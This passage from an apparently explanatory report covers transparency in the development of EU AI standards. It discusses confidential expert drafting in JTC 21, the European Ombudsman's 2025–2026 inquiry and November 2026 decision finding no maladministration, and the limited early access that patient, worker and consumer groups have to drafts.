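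The distinction is clear in law but weaker in practice, because by the time of the enquiry the experts have already settled the structure of the standard and most of its compromises. A hospital can still object to a sentence, but it will have trouble adding a category of errors that nobody considered. Confidentiality does make it easier for an expert to disagree with an employer, because the employer cannot read the minutes, but the Commission does not mention this advantage in its argument.

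Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In April 2026, Anjinho (2026) requested a meeting to find out whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies. Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Two days later, her office announced the result as a request, under the title *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

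The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on these suggestions. Organisations that represent patients, workers or benefit claimants can already try to join the work, and ETUC and the consumer group ANEC take part in JTC 21. Those that wait for the public draft of Part 5 may not see it until after the duties it explains have begun.
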